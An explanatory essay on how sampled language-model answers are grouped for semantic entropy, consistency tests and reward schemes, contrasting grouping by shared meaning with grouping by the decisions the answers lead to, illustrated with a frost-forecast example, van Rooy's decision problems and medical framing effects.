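# Defining answer equivalence by downstream decisions rather than by shared meaning

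## Grouping sampled answers by meaning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most systems choose each token partly at random, so asking a model the same question ten times can produce ten different texts. Many methods for checking and training these models start from a set of sampled answers and need a rule for which ones count as the same. The usual rule is shared meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. An alternative rule counts two answers as the same when they would lead someone to the same decision. The two rules often give the same result, but when they don't, the same ten answers can mostly agree under one rule and differ widely under the other.

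Wordings vary because of how models generate text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A system that always took the most probable token would, in principle, produce the same text every time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems more commonly draw a token at random according to those probabilities, append it to the text so far and run the model again. Opening with "The" instead of "It's" leads to a different sentence, even if both sentences state the same fact. The survey gives "10 cents" and "$0.10" as an example of two outputs that differ in form but express the same answer.

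### Semantic entropy

Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is a standard measure of a model's uncertainty about its output. The sum runs over the possible outputs, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one output is certain and, for a fixed number of outputs, highest when all are equally probable. Applying it to raw text is a problem because every change of wording counts as a different outcome.

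In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate the problem with two imagined sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?". In the first, the model produces "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. In the second, "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability. The entropy over texts is 0.94 in both cases (using natural logarithms), although Paris has nine tenths of the probability in the second set. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers lowers the second set's entropy to 0.33, while the first set's stays at 0.94 because no two of its answers mean the same thing.

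Their method, semantic entropy, makes this correction by sampling several answers to one question, grouping them by meaning, adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and taking the entropy over the groups. For a question x, the probability of a group c is p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in c. The semantic entropy is −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the groups.

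Most of the difficulty is in sorting the answers into groups. Kuhn and his co-authors use entailment to do this. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. Both directions are necessary because "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the reverse. The test also has to take the question into account. The word "Paris" by itself asserts nothing and entails nothing, but as a reply to the question about France it makes the same claim as the full sentence. Two answers that entail each other in the context of their question are *meaning-equivalent*, and the word "meaning" has that sense from here on.

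The procedure uses a second, smaller language model to test for entailment. It attaches the question to each answer, passes each pair of answers to this model in both orders, and treats the two as equivalent only if the output is "entailment" both times. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and opens a new group when none matches. Kuhn and his co-authors checked the model's outputs against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and CoQA (questions about a given passage). The model was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA.

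A simpler version doesn't need the model's own probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count the answers in each group and divide by the total, so a group with three of ten answers gets a probability of 0.3. They needed this for GPT-4, which did not then expose its probabilities, and found that it performed about as well as the original. The usual sample of ten answers is rather small. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that counts from small samples gave entropies that were too low on average, compared with an estimate from a hundred answers, because small samples miss some of the meanings the model could produce. Under one simple model of how common the different meanings are, ten answers are expected to miss at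 least one meaning if there are more than four.

Researchers usually judge such a measure by how well it identifies wrong answers. The standard score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and his co-authors report 0.83 for semantic entropy and 0.80 for raw-text entropy adjusted for answer length. The later study found a wider gap, with semantic entropy averaging 0.790 and raw-text entropy 0.691 across 30 combinations of task and model. The gap is probably wider partly because the later study asked for whole sentences, which can vary in wording far more than the word or two needed to answer a trivia question.

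The number of groups alone is also informative. With ten samples per question on TriviaQA, the answers fell into 1.89 groups on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. But no such measure can detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call confabulations, errors that change with the random seed. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which differs by only one letter but is a different answer.

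### Where the groups are used

Grouping is best known for its use in uncertainty estimation, but consistency tests also rely on it. These tests put the same question to a model in several wordings and check whether the answers agree. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on paraphrases screened for identical meaning, with random sampling switched off so that any change had to come from the phrasing. In the worst case, 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. Such figures depend on what counts as a conflict. For the mathematics questions, Faghih and colleagues treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, but comparing the character strings would have recorded a disagreement.

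The third use is in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-reward outputs more likely, and some reward schemes compute an answer's reward from the other answers to the same prompt. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), for example, the reward for an answer is the probability of the meaning group it falls into. The grouping rule therefore helps determine which behaviour training reinforces.

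### Equivalence relations and partitions

All three uses assume that the answers can be sorted so that each one is in exactly one group. This requires an *equivalence relation*, a rule for "counts as the same" with three properties. It is reflexive, meaning every answer counts as the same as itself. It is symmetric, meaning that if A counts as the same as B, then B counts as the same as A. It is also transitive, meaning that if A counts as the same as B and B counts as the same as C, then A counts as the same as C. Any equivalence relation sorts a set of answers into non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole set. Such a set of groups is called a *partition*, and any partition also defines an equivalence relation, "belongs to the same group as".

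Plausible equivalence rules tend to fail on transitivity. Suppose two temperature forecasts count as the same if they differ by no more than two degrees. Then 1 °C matches −1 °C and −1 °C matches −3 °C, but 1 °C does not match −3 °C, so there is no principled way to choose a group for −1 °C. Mutual entailment is transitive in logic, but the models that judge it make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their working relation is not strictly transitive, so the groups may depend on the order in which the procedure compares the answers. They found that this caused no noticeable problem on ordinary outputs. Grouping was much harder for the near-nonsense that their model wrote at a high sampling temperature (a setting that makes improbable tokens more frequent), where the accuracy of the equivalence judgements dropped to 61%.

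Other methods use graded similarity scores or distances between answers instead of sorting them into separate groups. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, only the cluster-based methods use a true equivalence relation. Those methods are the relevant ones here because the comparison between meaning and decisions is easiest to state for partitions.

One partition of a set of answers is *finer* than another if each of its groups lies inside one of the other's groups. The other partition is then *coarser*. Sorting answers by exact wording gives a finer partition than sorting them by meaning, as long as answers with the same wording have the same meaning in the context of the question. Some partitions can't be ranked this way because each separates answers that the other keeps together.

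The performance of these methods appears to depend a good deal on the rule for comparing answers, as well as on the entropy formula applied afterwards. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that researchers have refined how comparisons are turned into one number but have borrowed the comparison tools from other tasks. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming the city as France's capital. A general-purpose text encoder rated contradictory answers as too similar, with an average of 0.91 for pairs that disagreed on the key fact. Hoche and colleagues trained their own comparison model and put it into existing methods, which improved results in 120 of 126 test settings. The best version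 reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

Even with better tools, someone has to judge which distinctions between answers matter, and that depends on what the answers are for. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs the model that groups the answers to ignore expressions of confidence, so "I think it's Jupiter" and "Jupiter" count as the same answer. This is sensible for marking a quiz, but less obviously so for deciding whether to look the answer up. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where their grouping was too fine. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Their procedure put these answers in separate groups and flagged a probable confabulation, although they considered the distinction "probably irrelevant" in that context.

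### Decision problems and the frost example

Decision theory describes what an answer is for as a *decision problem*, which consists of a set of available actions, a utility for each action in each possible state of the world (a number for how good the result would be), and the probabilities the decision-maker assigns to those states. Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of choosing whether to spend a year living on a boat. Living on board has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If the chance that the boat is seaworthy is 50%, living on board has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying at home.

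In the same example, a surveyor's report that lowered the chance to 40% would reduce the expected utility of living on board to 92, making it better to stay at home. A report that raised the chance to 90% would change the beliefs much more but would not change the choice.

In a smaller running example, a gardener asks a language model how cold it will get tonight, and the system samples ten answers. Two are −4 °C, three are −2 °C, one is −1 °C, two are 1 °C, one is 2 °C and one is 5 °C. The unknown state of the world is tonight's lowest temperature, and the utilities reflect the loss of the plants if they freeze uncovered and the little effort wasted if they are covered unnecessarily. The gardener covers the plants if the answer is 0 °C or below and leaves them uncovered otherwise. A road service that receives the same ten answers spreads grit if the answer is 2 °C or below.

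| Answer | Samples | Group by meaning | Gardener | Road service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 °C | 2 | 1 | cover | grit |
| −2 °C | 3 | 2 | cover | grit |
| −1 °C | 1 | 3 | cover | grit |
| 1 °C | 2 | 4 | leave uncovered | grit |
| 2 °C | 1 | 5 | leave uncovered | grit |
| 5 °C | 1 | 6 | leave uncovered | no grit |

The ten answers form six groups when sorted by meaning, since no two of these temperatures entail each other. Sorting by the gardener's decision gives two groups, of six and four answers, and sorting by the road service's decision gives two groups, of nine and one. Both partitions are coarser than the partition by meaning. Neither is finer than the other, because only the gardener's decision separates −1 °C from 1 °C and only the road service's separates 2 °C from 5 °C.

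Kuhn and his co-authors appeal to decisions when they argue for grouping by meaning. "For decision-problems relying on NLG," they write, "*meaning* is usually an invariance", where NLG is natural language generation and an invariance is a feature that stays fixed while the wording changes. The argument works for the gardener when only the wording differs, because "−2 °C" and "two degrees below zero" both lead to covered plants. But −4 °C also leads to covered plants, and grouping by meaning counts it as a different answer from −2 °C. If differences in wording can be ignored because they don't change what anyone does, some differences in meaning can be ignored for the same reason. The word "usually" leaves open when meaning is the right criterion for grouping answers.

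## What it means for two answers to lead to the same decision

Someone who acts on answers follows a *decision rule* δ, which maps each possible answer to exactly one action. Two answers s and s′ are *decision-equivalent* if δ(s) = δ(s′). The gardener covers the plants whether the answer is −4 °C or −1 °C, so these two answers are decision-equivalent, but −1 °C and 1 °C are not. Information economists use the term "decision rule" in the same way. In *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (Marschak 1974, first published in 1963), the user of information chooses a channel that produces messages together with a decision rule that associates each message with an act.

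"Leads to the same action" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because a function that maps each answer to an action sorts the answers into non-overlapping groups. Sorting ten answers this way also takes only ten separate judgements, one for each answer, whereas sorting them by entailment can take up to 45 pairwise comparisons, each in both directions, and the results may be inconsistent.

The rule has to cover replies that contain no usable answer. If a model replies that it can't predict the weather, the gardener still has to decide whether to cover the plants. A gardener who leaves them uncovered when there is no forecast would treat this refusal like an answer of 5 °C. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026), which compares two kinds of interface through which language models operate software, instead excludes unusable outputs and reports them separately. The experimenters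 sampled an agent's next step repeatedly at the same point in a task, decoded each output into a proposed action where they could, and took the entropy over the decoded actions. This method requires separate reporting of failures because, if four outputs in ten can't be decoded and the other six propose the same action, the entropy is zero even though the agent would fail to act four times in ten.

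Some researchers come close to grouping answers by decision without stating a rule. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, prompts a model to group answers that "recommend the same drug, drug class, diagnosis, or management". These criteria can conflict, because two answers may agree on the diagnosis but not on the treatment, and the model is also told to put incompatible plans in different groups. Sharing at least one of these features is not transitive either, since A and B may share a diagnosis and B and C a drug while A and C share none of them. The researchers inspected 50 groups by hand and argued that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That may be true for their purpose, but naming the decision, such as which drug to prescribe, would remove most of the ambiguity.

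### Equal beliefs, equal payoffs and equal actions

An answer usually affects an action by changing what someone believes. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) model a user who reads a text, forms a probability forecast about some question, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss under that forecast. In their example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a model, comes to believe there is a 20% chance the patient has condition A and an 80% chance the patient has condition B, and chooses a treatment accordingly.

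In this model, two answers can have the same effect at three different points. Let P(w | s) be the probability that the decision-maker gives to state w after receiving answer s, and let U(a, w) be the utility, or payoff, of action a in that state. The expected payoff of the action is then

EU(a | s) = Σ P(w | s) U(a, w), summed over the states w.

Two answers s and s′ produce equal beliefs if P(w | s) = P(w | s′) for every state w. They are payoff-equivalent if every action a has the same expected utility after both, so that EU(a | s) = EU(a | s′). They are decision-equivalent if the decision-maker chooses the same action after both.

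If two answers lead to the same beliefs, each action has the same payoff under both, because the sum has the same terms. The best action is then also the same, provided the decision-maker always breaks ties in the same way. The partition by beliefs is therefore at least as fine as the partition by payoffs, which is at least as fine as the partition by decisions. All of this assumes that the answer affects the action only through beliefs about the state. The assumption fails if, for example, a gardener expects the same temperature after either answer but acts differently because one has an alarming tone.

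Neither implication works in reverse. Suppose that frost at −4 °C costs the gardener 100, frost at −1 °C costs 40, and temperatures above zero do no damage. Covering the plants costs 5 and protects them completely. If the gardener takes each answer to be certainly true, the payoffs are:

| Answer | Payoff if covered | Payoff if uncovered | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 °C | −5 | −100 | cover |
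| −1 °C | −5 | −40 | cover |
| 1 °C | −5 | 0 | leave uncovered |
| 5 °C | −5 | 0 | leave uncovered |

The answers 1 °C and 5 °C produce different beliefs but identical payoffs, so they would remain decision-equivalent whatever the cost of covering the plants. The answers −4 °C and −1 °C lead to the same action, but their payoffs differ because leaving the plants uncovered would be much worse at −4 °C. If the cost of covering rose to 50, the gardener would still cover the plants at −4 °C but not at −1 °C, so these two answers would no longer be decision-equivalent.

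Linglib's *Partition-Decision Adjunction*, part of a library that states linguistic theories as computer-checkable definitions and theorems, gives an even smaller example. One action has a payoff of 1 in the first of two worlds and 3 in the second, while the other action has a payoff of 0 in both. The first action is always best, so the decision-maker doesn't need to know which world is actual. The partition by payoffs is the coarsest one in which every action has a constant payoff within each group, so it still separates the two worlds. A partition can therefore be coarser than the partition by payoffs and still be fine enough to choose the best action.

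Marschak used payoff equivalence to simplify the description of a problem before solving it. In *Economics of Information Systems* (1969), he arranged the payoffs in a matrix with a row for each action and a column for each event. Events with identical columns count as one event, and actions with identical rows count as one action. The statistician Leonard Savage had already seen no point in distinguishing two acts with the same consequences in every state. Decision equivalence needs this simplification too. Otherwise it could count two answers as different just because one leads the gardener to fetch a blue sheet and the other a green one.

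The same paper also merges observations. If two observations are equally probable given each possible event, they lead to the same best action and Marschak treats them as one. This corresponds to equal beliefs, since by Bayes' theorem such observations change the decision-maker's probabilities in the same way. (Proportional probabilities would be enough for that.)

In Marschak's account, engineers measured information over arbitrary signs, and some philosophers and linguists then replaced the signs with classes of signs that had the same content. Kuhn and his co-authors took essentially the same step for language models with semantic entropy. Marschak thought the user's expected utility should also count, and quoted the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in support. Carnap had helped develop the content measure, but by 1966 he held that a person who chose by content alone, or by probability alone,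 "will sometimes be led to choices that are clearly wrong".

The finer relations have the practical advantage of requiring less knowledge of the user. Comparing beliefs doesn't require knowing the user's utilities. Band and colleagues trained their model to produce texts that lead readers to well-calibrated forecasts, partly because it is hard to trace how what users learn affects their decisions and the resulting rewards. A calibrated forecast is useful whatever the reader's losses are. Grouping by decision ignores more of the irrelevant differences between answers, but only for someone whose utilities and available actions are known. Reinforcement learning researchers face a similar choice in state abstraction, where they merge the states of an environment.

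### When an answer resolves a decision problem

Linguists studied how answers relate to decisions well before anyone needed to group the outputs of language models. Van Rooy (2003) gives the most detailed treatment in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*. He starts from a theory in which a question partitions the possible worlds into groups and a complete answer picks out one group. For example, a complete answer to "Who is sick?" settles whether each relevant person is sick.

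The same answer can be good enough in one situation and not in another. In an example van Rooy takes from earlier work, Jill is about to step off a plane in Helsinki when a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She answers "Helsinki", and the attendant is satisfied. When she gives the same answer to a taxi driver as she is about to step out of a taxi in Helsinki, the driver concludes that she doesn't really know. A passenger leaving a taxi presumably has to decide which way to walk, and the name of the city doesn't help with that.

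Van Rooy represents what the questioner needs as a decision problem, written as a triple ⟨P, U, A⟩ of probabilities, utilities and available actions. One of the paper's examples has three equally probable worlds, called u, v and w, and three actions:

| Action | Utility in u | Utility in v | Utility in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| a₃ | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The expected utilities are 2 for a₁, 3 for a₂ and 5/3 for a₃, so an agent who has to choose immediately takes a₂. Suppose that the agent first learns that the world is u. The best action is now a₁, with a utility of 4, whereas a₂ would have given −2. The answer is therefore worth 6. In general, if a₀ is the action that the agent would have taken without the answer, the value of learning C is

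UV\*(C) = maxₐ EU(a, C) − EU(a₀, C).

Statisticians call this the value of sample information. It is never negative, and is positive only if the answer changes the action. Learning that the world is v has no value by this measure, because the agent would have chosen a₂ anyway.

Van Rooy considers this too narrow, since an answer can also be relevant by strengthening a choice the agent has already made. A second measure, UV(C) = maxₐ EU(a, C) − maxₐ EU(a), compares the best available expected utility before and after the answer. Learning that the world is v is then worth 7 − 3 = 4. This measure can be negative. If the agent learns only that the world is u or v, the best available expected utility falls to 2.5 and the answer is worth −0.5, although the agent has lost nothing by hearing it. The two measures have the same average over all possible answers to a question. If the agent will learn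 exactly which world is actual, both give an expected value of 2.

Decision-equivalent answers can differ in value. "The world is v" and "the world is v or w" both lead to a₂, but UV is 4 for the first answer and 2.5 for the second.

An answer *resolves* the decision problem if a single action is at least as good as all the others in every world the answer leaves open. "The world is v or w" resolves the problem above, because a₂ is at least as good as the other actions in both worlds. An agent with no information also chooses a₂, but the problem is unresolved because a₁ would be better in u. So an answer that resolves the problem can be decision-equivalent to one that doesn't, and knowing which decision an answer leads to isn't enough to tell whether the agent has reason to ask further questions.

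The same definition determines how much detail an answer needs. If a decision depends only on which city someone lives in, "Amsterdam" resolves it as well as "Amsterdam West", and van Rooy counts the shorter answer as better because the extra detail is useless. Someone who wants to send a letter needs the full address. Another example is a game won by whoever has the more valuable Beatles autograph, where John Lennon's is worth more than George Harrison's, which is worth more than Ringo Starr's. A player might have any combination of the three, but van Rooy counts only three resolving answers, one for each Beatle, so having both Lennon's and Starr's autographs counts as the same answer as having only Lennon's.

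Van Rooy goes further and concludes from such cases that the decision problem helps determine what the question means. If that is right, grouping by meaning and grouping by decision differ less than they seem to, because a full account of the context would include the asker's purpose. The entailment procedures used with language models include the question but usually not the reason for asking it. Even on van Rooy's view, "Amsterdam" and "Amsterdam West" express different propositions, so a strict entailment test would still separate them.

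An answer can resolve a decision problem without addressing the question, a complication that van Rooy mentions but sets aside. If the gardener asks how cold it will get and learns that a neighbour has already moved the plants indoors, there is nothing left to decide. Decision equivalence would put this reply in the same group as "5 °C". Van Rooy suggests also requiring that the answer be about the question. A method for grouping a model's answers would need a similar check if it must also detect irrelevant replies.

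### Worlds with more than one best action

For each action a, van Rooy defines a proposition a\*, the set of worlds in which no other action is strictly better. In the numerical example, a₁\* is {u}, a₂\* is {v, w} and a₃\* is {w}. These sets do not form a partition, because w belongs to two of them.

With a finite number of actions, every world has at least one best action, so the propositions cover all the worlds. They overlap wherever actions tie for best, so they form a partition only if each world has exactly one best action.

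In ordinary questions, two actions are often tied for best. Suppose someone wants an Italian newspaper and can walk either to the station or to the palace. In world u only the station sells one, in v only the palace does, and in w both do. The standard theory gives the question "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" three complete answers, one for each world. But walking to the station is best in u and w, and walking to the palace is best in v and w, so the propositions corresponding to the two actions are {u, w} and {v, w}. The reply "at the station, at least" doesn't settle whether the palace also sells the paper, but it resolves the decision. Van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, uses the decision problem in the same way to explain when naming one place is enough and when the questioner needs a full list.

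Because of this overlap, two answers cannot be defined as equivalent whenever some action is best under both. By that definition, "both places" would be equivalent to "only the station" and to "only the palace", but "only the station" and "only the palace" would not be equivalent to each other. The relation is therefore not transitive, as an equivalence relation must be.

Defining equivalence by a decision rule avoids the problem because δ gives each answer a single action. Someone who goes to the station whenever it sells the paper groups "both places" with "only the station", while someone who prefers the palace groups it with "only the palace". Neither grouping loses any expected utility compared with knowing which world is actual. If finding a newspaper has a utility of 1 and each world is equally probable, walking to the station without asking has an expected utility of 2/3. Learning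 which world is actual raises this to 1, and so does learning only whether the station sells the paper. Linglib's *Van Rooy (2003): Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems* includes the general result that every partition whose groups all resolve a decision problem has the same value as complete information.

Two people with the same beliefs and utilities can sort the same answers into different groups and do equally well. The definition refers to the decision rule because the decision problem alone doesn't always determine the groups.

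### Believing an answer or weighing it as evidence

Van Rooy's agent treats the answer as true and rules out every world incompatible with it. This is reasonable when a knowledgeable person gives the answer, but language models make mistakes. "The decision an answer causes" can therefore mean either what someone would do if they believed the answer outright, or what they would do if they weighed it as evidence together with everything else they know.

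Marschak (1968), in *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding*, describes having to decide on a Thursday whether to fly to an important appointment on Saturday. He could consult a barometer, among other guides to the weather. The barometer shows high pressure with probability 80% if the weather is going to be good, and low pressure with probability 80% if it is going to be deadly. His prior probability for deadly weather is 10%.

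By Bayes' theorem, a high reading lowers that probability to 0.02/0.74, or about 3%, and a low reading raises it to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. Whether the two readings lead to different actions depends on how bad missing the appointment would be. If missing it is a tenth as bad as dying, Marschak should fly after a high reading and stay after a low one. If it is only a hundredth as bad, even a 3% risk of death is too high, and he should stay after either reading. The readings are then decision-equivalent, although they mean different things and produce very different beliefs. Marschak's 1969 paper calls an inquiry "useless" to a particular user if it has no more value than no information, and the barometer would be useless to him in that case.

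The gardener's groups also change, even with the same answers and utilities, if the gardener allows for the model's errors instead of believing each answer outright. Covering the plants lowers utility by 5, and frost on uncovered plants lowers it by 40, so covering is worthwhile whenever the probability of frost is above 5/40, or 12.5%. Suppose that, from experience with the model's errors, the gardener puts this probability at 20% after an answer of 1 °C, 10% after 2 °C and 1% after 5 °C. The expected damage to uncovered plants is then 8, 4 and 0.4, so the gardener covers them at 1 °C but not at 2 °C or 5 °C. If the gardener also covers them at every answer below zero, the ten sampled answers form groups of eight and two, instead of the earlier six and four.

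The grouping also depends on what else the decision-maker knows. In July, a gardener might dismiss an answer of −1 °C as an obvious mistake and leave the plants uncovered whatever the model's output. All ten answers would then be in one group, even though they varied as much as before.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how far people defer to an AI system in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the system's recommendation when it differs from their own. Someone who believes every recommendation outright has a reliance level of 1. The best reliance level is that of a rational decision-maker, who follows the system only when doing so has the higher expected payoff. Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways people fall short of this. They may follow the system too often or too rarely, or they may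 follow it at the right rate but in the wrong cases. Either way, their actual decision rule differs from the rational one, so a researcher who groups answers by the decisions they lead to has to specify which rule defines the groups.

Outright belief is the simpler assumption because it requires no estimate of the model's reliability. It also fits software that acts on a model's output without checking it. For people it is often unrealistic, especially when one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other, as in the gardener's case.

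### Why "nearly as good" does not define groups

Requiring exactly the same action may seem too strict. Suppose the gardener also has a greenhouse and sets its heater according to the forecast, and each degree of forecast error causes a loss of 1 through wasted fuel or slower growth. Each forecast temperature now leads to a slightly different setting, so grouping answers by exact action gives the same groups as grouping them by meaning. A natural remedy is to count two answers as the same if acting on one when the other is correct would be nearly as good as acting on the correct one, with a tolerance of 1 °C.

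Like the rule that matched forecasts within two degrees of each other, this relation is not transitive. Acting on 2 °C when the correct answer is 1 °C gives a loss of 1, as does acting on 3 °C when the correct answer is 2 °C, but acting on 3 °C when the correct answer is 1 °C gives a loss of 2.

A procedure can still produce groups from such a relation, but the groups depend on the procedure. McCabe and colleagues describe the usual approach in semantic entropy as greedy, because it assigns answers one by one. If each new answer is compared with the first member of each group, the order 2, 1, 3 puts all three temperatures together, while the order 1, 2, 3 puts 3 °C in a group by itself. Joining every answer to its neighbours removes the dependence on order, but a long enough chain of one-degree steps would put 1 °C and 20 °C in the same group. Rounding to fixed intervals gives a true partition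 but separates some temperatures only a fraction of a degree apart.

Similarity thresholds have the same weakness. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers if the cosine similarity of their numerical encodings is above 0.75, which means the angle between the encodings is less than about 41 degrees. An answer's encoding can be 40 degrees from each of two others that are 80 degrees apart. That answer then has a similarity of 0.77 to both of the others, but their similarity to each other is only 0.17.

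A decision rule with few actions gives a true partition, but it creates sharp boundaries. When the gardener weighs the forecasts as evidence, the boundary falls between 1 °C and 2 °C. Choosing the worse action would raise the expected loss by only 3 after an answer of 1 °C, where covering the plants is better, and by only 1 after 2 °C, where leaving them uncovered is better. If payoffs change gradually, differences near a boundary are typically this small, because the two actions are equally good at the boundary itself. Answers on either side still count as different decisions, even when the wrong action would be only slightly worse.

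## Cases where meaning and decision disagree

Two answers can have the same or different meanings, and can lead to the same or different decisions. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations for the gardener who believes every forecast outright.

| | Same decision | Different decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | "−2 °C" and "two degrees below zero" | "−1 °C" and "30 °F", if the gardener overlooks the F |
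| **Different meaning** | "−4 °C" and "−2 °C" | "−1 °C" and "1 °C" |

Grouping by decision puts pairs like −4 °C and −2 °C together even though they differ in meaning, which makes the decision groups coarser than the meaning groups, as happened with the ten forecasts. It can also separate pairs that grouping by meaning keeps together, like "−1 °C" and "30 °F". If a set of answers contains both types of pair, neither partition is finer than the other, and merging meaning groups can't produce the decision groups.

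### Equivalent figures and different treatments

A framing effect occurs when a change of wording that leaves the facts alone changes what people choose. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some groups read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, give the figures:

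| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment period | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Only 18% of those who read the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. The percentages living and dead add up to 100 in every row, so each set of figures entails the other.

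If the groups were otherwise alike, between 26% and 62% of people would have chosen differently after reading the other set of figures. The two descriptions are therefore decision-equivalent for some readers but not for others.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to each stage. But these changes gave people different information, so they are not cases of the same meaning leading to different decisions.

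The direction of a framing effect is hard to predict from the wording alone. In the classic framing experiments, people take more risks when they read about losses than about gains. *Numbers do not add up* describes the reverse pattern for medical treatments, where more people prefer surgery, the riskier option, when outcomes are described as lives saved. One explanation is that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths seems larger than that between 100 and 90 survivors.

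Some framing experiments may also compare descriptions that are not equivalent. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, attribute part of the effect to such mismatches. But when DeKay repeated the work in 2026 with 1,697 participants, the effect persisted with matched and complete descriptions. Those experiments used gains and losses rather than the lung-cancer figures, but they suggest that careless wording does not fully explain framing effects.

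Blume and colleagues explain the lung-cancer result without assuming that anyone failed to maximise expected utility. They start from descriptions of the world, rather than from the fixed list of possible states used in most decision theory. A *test* is a yes-or-no statement about the world, and a choice is an instruction such as "if t is true, do a, otherwise do b". The survival figures are one test, t₁, and the mortality figures are another, t₂. Someone who prefers surgery after reading the survival figures prefers "if t₁, surgery, otherwise a" to "if t₁, radiation, otherwise a", where a is any fixed alternative.

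In this framework, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are connected only through the decision-maker's *theory*, the set of statements that this person takes to be true in every state. If a patient's theory includes "k of 100 live if and only if 100 − k die", t₁ and t₂ hold in exactly the same states. Blume and colleagues prove that people whose preferences satisfy an axiom called cancellation, which implies transitivity, are indifferent between any two choices that their theory makes equivalent. A patient who has this theory and satisfies cancellation is therefore indifferent between surgery if t₁ and surgery if t₂, and likewise for radiation. By transitivity, the patient must rank surgery and radiation the same way after reading either set of figures.

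A patient whose theory lacks that statement can rank the treatments differently in the two frames and still maximise expected utility, because the patient considers it possible for one description to be true and the other false. Blume and colleagues suggest measuring the framing bias by the probability the patient gives to the states where this happens. They take no position on whether such a patient is irrational.

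The two descriptions are therefore decision-equivalent for a patient who satisfies the axiom and knows that survivors and deaths add up to 100, but often not for real patients. Suppose a model gives the survival figures in five of ten samples and the mortality figures in the other five. A researcher looking for factual errors should put all ten in one group, since they give the same prognosis. But a hospital that wants patients with the same prognosis to receive the same treatment has a reason to separate the survival samples from the mortality samples.

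### Units and hedges

The answers "−1 °C" and "30 °F" give the same temperature to the nearest degree Celsius, so a procedure that converts and rounds would group them together. A gardener who overlooks the F expects a very hot night and leaves the plants uncovered. A program that reads the number and discards the unit would make the same mistake. In both cases, answers with the same meaning lead to different actions because one of them is misread. Asking the model to answer only in Celsius would remove the problem. Without that instruction, a model that alternates between the two scales is unsafe for such a program even if every answer is correct, and only grouping by decision would reveal this.

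Hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think" are harder to deal with because they can carry useful information. Suppose a gardener puts the chance of frost at 8% after a forecast of "1 °C" but at 20% after "perhaps 1 °C". With the earlier threshold of 12.5%, the gardener leaves the plants uncovered after "1 °C" and covers them after "perhaps 1 °C".

Several published grouping procedures would merge these two answers. The instruction in *Calibration Is Not Enough* is to ignore expressions of confidence, including "strengtheners or weakeners", so "definitely 1 °C" would join the same group. Two people and another language model checked a sample of the resulting partitions and approved between 90% and 98% of them. All three worked from the same instruction, so their approval shows that the groups follow it but doesn't show that it suits someone who has to act on the answers.

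The instruction also affects what the study measures. The study tests methods that estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and one of its scores, stability, falls when a method gives different probabilities to answers in the same group. A method that gave a lower probability to "perhaps 1 °C" than to "1 °C" would therefore score lower on stability.

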